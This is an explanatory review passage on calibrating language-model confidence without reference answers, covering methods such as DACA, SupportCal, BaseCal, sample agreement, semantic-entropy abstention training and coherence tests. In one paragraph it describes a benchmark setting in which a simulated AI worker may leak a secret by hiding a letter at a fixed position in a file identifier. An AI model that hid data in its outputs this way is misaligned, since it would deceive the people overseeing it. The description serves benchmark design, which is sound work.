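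A model can match people's preferences without matching the facts, since 80% of people may prefer a false answer. The team therefore tested calibration separately, on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and MMLU. Preference training with DPO made a Mistral model less calibrated. Increasing $\alpha$ reversed this and eventually made the model better calibrated than it was before preference training, with similar accuracy.

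But in theory the method is equivalent to applying a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ to the DPO model's whole responses. For single-letter responses, this is ordinary temperature, so adjusting the DPO model's temperature after training might work as well. The calibration test doesn't include this control. For longer responses the two differ, because ordinary temperature flattens each token's distribution separately and soon produces nonsense.

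**Entropy calibration.** Cao and colleagues call a model calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its average loss on human text. Base models that continued Wikipedia articles and stories had too much entropy, and the gap grew as the text got longer. Lowering the temperature reduced the entropy but raised the loss on human text, so the models covered less of what people write. Instruction tuning also reduced entropy and raised the loss, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle correct its entropy without reducing diversity, by adjusting each token's probability according to how unpredictable the rest of the text would be, but the procedure is too slow to use in practice.

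This kind of calibration is an average, so it can hide errors that matter in question answering. Suppose every question has two candidate answers. On half the questions a model has 90% confidence and is right 85% of the time, and on the other half it has 60% confidence and is right 87% of the time. Its average entropy and average loss are both about 0.50 nats, so its entropy is calibrated. But its ECE is 0.16, and its more confident answers are slightly less accurate.

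Cao's team also defines diversity differently from Yu. They count a model as diverse if it gives reasonable probability to what people wrote. Under this definition, spreading guesses over 11 wrong names doesn't make a model more diverse unless it also makes "Harlan" more likely.

Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to sample from specified distributions, for example by giving a random number from a given normal distribution. One version of the training used the exact next-token probabilities, and the other used numbers drawn from the distribution. On 12 families of distributions not used in training, both versions typically cut the distance between the samples and the target by a factor of two to four.

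Training also made answers more varied on requests that had nothing to do with numbers. When Qwen3-14B was asked for a random city, animal or food, the share of its answers that differed from all its earlier ones rose from 11% to 49% after training on exact probabilities. Arithmetic reasoning got worse in many of the models.

Baldelli's team explicitly separates this skill from uncertainty about facts, and the training data doesn't indicate which factual answers are right. The results show that a model can learn to vary its output on request, even across very different kinds of prompt. If the entropy of factual answers rises after diversity training, the cause could therefore be this general habit rather than doubt about the answers.

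## Calibrating and checking a model without reference answers

A company that runs a chatbot may have millions of user questions but no reference answers. It can still adjust the model's confidence to match a proxy for accuracy, such as the base model's confidence or the agreement among sampled answers. Checking whether the adjusted confidence is right is much harder, because tests that don't use reference answers can detect some kinds of miscalibration but can't show that a model is calibrated.

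### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Post-training often makes a well-calibrated base model overconfident, so Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model as a guide for correcting it. Their method, DACA (disagreement-aware confidence alignment), fits a single temperature $\tau$ on multiple-choice questions. Let $p_i$ be the base model's probability for option $i$, and $z_i$ the post-trained model's raw score for it. The simplest approach is to choose the $\tau$ that minimizes the average, over a set of unlabelled questions, of

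$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{\text{softmax}_i(z/\tau)}.$$

Softmax turns raw scores into probabilities. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two models' probabilities are identical. The formula does not use reference answers.

This approach goes wrong where the two models choose different answers. Suppose a question has two options, the base model gives A a probability of 0.6, and the post-trained model gives B 0.9. To match the base model, B's probability would have to fall to 0.4, but raising the temperature can only bring it down towards 0.5. The best temperature for this question is therefore infinite. Because all questions share one temperature, such cases raise it and make the model underconfident on the others too.

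The base model's confidence also applies to its own answer, which may be worse than the post-trained model's. Suppose a perfectly calibrated base model disagrees with the post-trained model on 30% of questions, and on those questions the base model is right 25% of the time and the post-trained model is right 45% of the time. If the post-trained model copied the base model's confidence exactly, it would be underconfident by 6 percentage points on average across all questions.

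DACA avoids both problems by fitting the temperature only on questions where the models agree. It lowered the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7 to 8.6 percentage points, averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU. Temperature scaling with labels lowered it to 9.7, and DACA also achieved a lower ECE than this method on two of the other three models. This is probably because each subject has few labelled validation questions, which makes the temperatures fitted with labels noisy.

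Luo and colleagues also applied DACA to versions of Llama-3.1-8B from successive stages of post-training. These are the results on MedMCQA:

| Post-training | ECE before | ECE after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9 | 4.6 |
| SFT and DPO | 25.1 | 5.4 |
| SFT, DPO and a correctness reward | 25.2 | 6.0 |

The three versions differ by 10 points before the correction and by less than 1.5 afterwards. Most of the extra miscalibration after DPO was therefore an error of scale that a single temperature can correct.

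DACA can also use a different model's base version as the guide. With the base version of Gemma-3-12B as the guide, it lowered the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on MedMCQA from 21.2 to 7.0.

### Giving disagreements some weight

Dropping every disagreement discards a lot of data. *SupportCal*, by a different team (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), found a median disagreement rate of 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of math word problems. As the team added disagreements back at full weight, ECE fell until about half were included, then rose.

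Some disagreements do no harm, and the SupportCal paper gives the condition. If question $n$ has weight $w_n$ and its raw scores have a plain average of $\bar z_n$, the best temperature is finite exactly when

$$\sum_n w_n \left( \sum_i p_{n,i}\, z_{n,i} - \bar z_n \right) > 0.$$

Suppose the post-trained model gives four options raw scores of 3.0, 2.9, 0 and 0, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.78, 0.01 and 0.01. The models choose different options, but the base model favors one that the post-trained model also scores highly. The average score weighted by the base model's probabilities is 2.86, which is higher than the plain average of 1.48, so this question supports a finite temperature. It is a counterexample to the DACA paper's rule that the temperature becomes infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than $1/k$, where $k$ is the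 number of options. That rule holds in general only for two options.

SupportCal keeps agreements at a weight of 1 and gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1. It divides the base model's probability for the post-trained model's choice by its probability for its own favorite. If the base model gives A 0.5 and B 0.3, and the post-trained model chooses B, the ratio is 0.6. SupportCal then averages the same ratio over a few other base models of similar size. If that average is 0.7, the question's weight is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. The fitted temperature is

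$$\hat\tau = \arg\min_{\tau > 0} \frac{\sum_n w_n D_n(\tau)}{\sum_n w_n},$$

where $D_n(\tau)$ is the divergence for question $n$. The table shows average ECE in percentage points. Option shuffling, which averages a model's predictions over different orders of the options, needs neither labels nor a base model.

| Dataset | Models | Uncorrected | Option shuffling | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
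| MedMCQA | 12 | 31.9 | 18.0 | 6.65 | 5.07 |
| MathQA | 7 | 26.4 | 7.5 | 7.79 | 5.70 |

SupportCal's gains over DACA are small compared with DACA's own gains, and they are uneven. On MathQA, Yi-1.5-9B accounts for more than half of the average gain across seven models, and two of the seven improved by less than 0.1 points. Option shuffling beat SupportCal on three of the seven.

Both datasets are multiple choice. The team fitted the temperatures without labels, but needed reference answers to check whether the temperatures worked, because every ECE in the table is computed from those answers.

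In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), members of the DACA team propose another way to use disagreements between the base and post-trained models. They find the internal layer where the two models' predictions split, then choose a temperature that makes the post-trained model's score for its answer as evenly spread over the remaining layers as the base model's. On multiple-choice questions, this gave Gemma-3-27B an ECE of 5.2 points, compared with 16.8 for DACA.

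### Free-form answers

DACA can handle free-form answers if the confidence score is P(True), which turns each answer into a two-option question. On TruthfulQA, this lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 31.0 to 5.2 points.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, take a more direct route. They feed the post-trained model's answer to its base model and use the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. The table shows ECE in points, averaged over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

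| Dataset | Post-trained model's own token probabilities | Base model's token probabilities | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 24.2 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Natural Questions | 48.3 | 26.4 | 8.4 |
| SQuAD | 52.4 | 27.7 | 8.2 |

On TriviaQA, using the base model works nearly as well as using labelled data. On the other two datasets the error is still above 26 points, and a user without labels could not tell whether their dataset was more like TriviaQA or the other two.

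Average token probability may be part of the problem. If the three tokens of a name have probabilities of 0.2, 1 and 1, the average is 0.73, although the probability of the whole name is only 0.2. The strongest evidence that base models are calibrated on free-form questions uses a different score, the share of sampled answers with the same meaning.

In the BaseCal experiments, temperatures fitted on one labelled dataset and used on another gave an ECE 8.9 points worse on average than temperatures fitted on the right dataset. One version of BaseCal learns to reconstruct the base model's final internal state from the post-trained model's, and its ECE hardly changed when it was moved between datasets.

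Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that confidence borrowed from base models was poorly calibrated for reasoning models. They use agreement between samples instead, and need only two answers per question:

1. Sample an answer to each unlabelled question and record its average token probability.
2. Sample a second answer and record 1 if it agrees with the first, or 0 if it doesn't.
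3. Pool all the questions and fit a step function that never falls as token probability rises, to predict how often answers agree.
4. For a new question, generate one answer and read its confidence off the step function.

One pair of answers shows very little about its question, but pairs pooled from many questions are informative. For example, if the paired answers agree on 150 of the 200 questions where the token probability is near 0.9, a new answer with that probability gets a confidence of 0.75.

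This calibrates the model to its own consistency. Let $C$ be the reported confidence, $S$ the chance that another sample would agree with the answer, and $Z$ its correctness (1 or 0). Then

$$\bigl|E[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \le \bigl|E[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|E[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|.$$

With more unlabelled questions, the gap between confidence and agreement shrinks towards zero, but the gap between agreement and correctness stays the same and can't be measured without labels.

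In these experiments that gap was fairly small. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, average ECE fell from 19.7 points to 6.9, compared with 5.1 for a similar method trained on correctness labels. On the question-answering datasets it was 9.4, better than the 14.4 Zollo and colleagues got by measuring agreement over 100 samples. ECE is probably this low because token probability separates the questions poorly (its AUROC was 0.65 overall, against 0.84 for the 100 samples). Each confidence level therefore mixes many kinds of question, and repeated wrong answers can cancel out right answers that vary.

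### Training a model to abstain

A model's own uncertainty can also serve as a training signal. In an early example, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024), Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues sampled one answer to each training question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.1 and ten more at 1.0, then computed the semantic entropy of the ten. If the entropy was above a threshold, the training target was "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, the target was the model's low-temperature answer. They then fine-tuned the model on these targets.

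To score the result, they combined wrong answers with missed right ones. If a model answers $I$ of $N$ questions incorrectly and $R$ correctly, and refuses the rest, its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (N - R)^2}{2N^2}},$$

where lower is better. A model that answers everything with 70% accuracy scores 0.30. One that answers only ten of 2,500 questions, also with 70% accuracy, scores 0.71. By this measure, training on semantic entropy matched or beat an earlier method that used correctness labels to decide when the model should abstain. But Tjandra and colleagues chose the threshold on a labelled validation set, so the procedure wasn't entirely free of labels.

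The method reinforces an error when a model repeats the same wrong answer. If all ten samples say that the Broncos wore orange in Super Bowl 50, the entropy is 0 and "Orange" becomes a training target. A stricter threshold can't prevent this. The lowest the team tried, 0.25 nats, already excludes a 9-to-1 split (0.33 nats), but unanimous errors still pass. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the wrong answer, which probably makes it harder to detect later. The method also fails if the grouping separates right answers that are worded differently, because the model then learns to say it doesn't know the answer to a question it can answer correctly.

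### Testing whether confidences fit together

Even without knowing any right answers, someone can check whether a model's confidences are consistent with each other. Matta and colleagues developed several tests of this kind:

| Test | Requirement | Reference answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Confidences in all rival answers add up to 1 | None |
| Rewording | A paraphrase of the question gets the same confidence | None |
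| Entailment | A two-step question gets no more confidence than its second step alone | For the first step |
| Product | Confidence in a two-step question equals the product of the confidences in its steps | For the first step |

If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidences in rival answers should total at most 1. A higher total proves that the model is overconfident, on average, across those answers. Suppose a model gives tungsten a confidence of 0.9, rhenium 0.8 and osmium 0.7. At most one of them is right, so accuracy over the three answers is at most 33%, while average confidence is 80%. The model is overconfident by at least about 47 percentage points on average, whichever metal is right. In general, if $m$ rival answers have a total confidence of $T$, average overconfidence is at least $(T - 1)/m$. The model's confidence in its leading answer could still be accurate,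 because this bound applies only to the average.

P(True) missed a total of 1 by 4.1 on average, almost as badly as stated confidence. Agreement among samples passes automatically.

Answering a two-step question such as "Where was the film's director born?" involves finding the director and then the birthplace. In the entailment test, the model is given the director's name and has to find only the birthplace. The Qwen reasoning model failed this test in 31% of cases, with agreement as the confidence score. In smaller tests of other models, the failure rate ranged from 14% to 40%, but the standard errors imply only about 14 to 40 questions per model.

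The 31% figure can include violations caused by sampling noise as well as by incoherence. Each confidence is estimated from 16 samples, and if the true confidence in both questions were 0.7, chance alone would produce a violation about 42% of the time.

A perfectly coherent model can also fail the test. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to a famous director having made the film, and 100% to one birthplace for that director. Its confidence in its answer to the two-step question, where the film's director was born, is then at least 90%. If the prompt then names the correct director, who is obscure, the model may not assign a high probability to any birthplace, and its confidence should fall. The product test has the same flaw.

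A better version would fill in the model's own answer to the first step, which would also remove the need for reference answers. If the model is coherent, its confidence in the two-step question must be at least its confidence in that first answer multiplied by its confidence in the second step given that answer.

Passing the tests doesn't show that a model is calibrated. Stated confidence violated the entailment rule in only 4.9% of cases, because it was close to 1 for almost everything. A model that gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded has perfectly coherent confidences but is always wrong. Conversely, a model that reports its overall accuracy of 70% for every answer is calibrated on the answers it gives, but it fails the total test when it is asked about a rival answer, because the two confidences add up to 140%.

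Training may also move coherence and calibration in opposite directions. Matta and colleagues report that a Llama model with additional RLHF was slightly better calibrated than its comparison model (a root-mean-square error of 0.325 against 0.365), but did 15% worse on the product test and had a lower AUROC (0.50 against 0.59). The detailed results list the comparison model's figures under a newer Llama version, so the two models may differ in more than RLHF.

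### Questions with known probabilities

Another way to avoid reference answers is to construct questions so that the exact probability of each answer can be calculated. The benchmark *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) does this with three simulated settings: peer review, loan defaults, and an AI worker that may be leaking a secret. A program draws the facts of each case at random and applies a fixed rule to decide the outcome. It then writes a memo that leaves out some of the facts. The model reads the memo and gives the probability of the outcome.

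In the leak setting, the secret is one letter of the alphabet. Half the time the worker hides it at a fixed position in a 16-letter file identifier, and otherwise all the letters are random. The memo gives the identifier and a range of $m$ letters that contains the secret. If the worker leaked the secret, the letter at that position is always in the range. If not, it falls in the range with probability $m/26$. When the letter is in the range, the probability of a leak is therefore

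$$\frac{1}{1 + m/26} = \frac{26}{26 + m},$$

which is 0.765 for a range of eight letters.

Ordinary calibration tests have to group many answers, because each question has only one outcome. Here the researchers can score each reported probability $q$ against the true one, $p$, using the KL divergence

$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

If the true probability is 0.765 and the model assigns 0.95, the score is 0.20 nats. Unlike ECE, this measure also penalizes a model that assigns the average probability to every memo.

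The memos don't explain the rules, so models can learn them only from example memos with their outcomes. More examples didn't always help. On peer review, going from 0 to 50 examples improved the average score of Jev, a model designed for decisions, from 0.248 to 0.203 (lower is better), but worsened GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411.

The benchmark can also test calibration measures. When Dai and colleagues fed the true probabilities into a measure of calibration within subgroups, the measured error was above zero at every sample size they tried, because the measure has the same kind of small-sample bias as ECE.

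The study doesn't test whether a good score carries over to factual questions, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. In the simulations, the uncertainty comes from facts the memo leaves out and is the same for every reader, whereas on a trivia question it comes from gaps in what the particular model learned. A model could estimate loan defaults well from examples and still be certain of a false birthplace. The benchmark also scores only probabilities that models report directly, so it doesn't test agreement or semantic entropy. Researchers could test for transfer by scoring several training regimes on both the simulations and a fresh set of labelled factual questions, and comparing the rankings.

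### Looking answers up

A program could instead search for documents about each question and mark the model's answer against them. The resulting correctness labels can be wrong if the search misses a page that supports a right answer or finds one that repeats a wrong answer. The second error is especially troublesome for calibration because a model can learn a common mistake from the web and repeat it with full confidence, and a search of the same web may then confirm it. These labels therefore need the same human check as any other automatic marking, in every training regime, with particular attention to confident answers.
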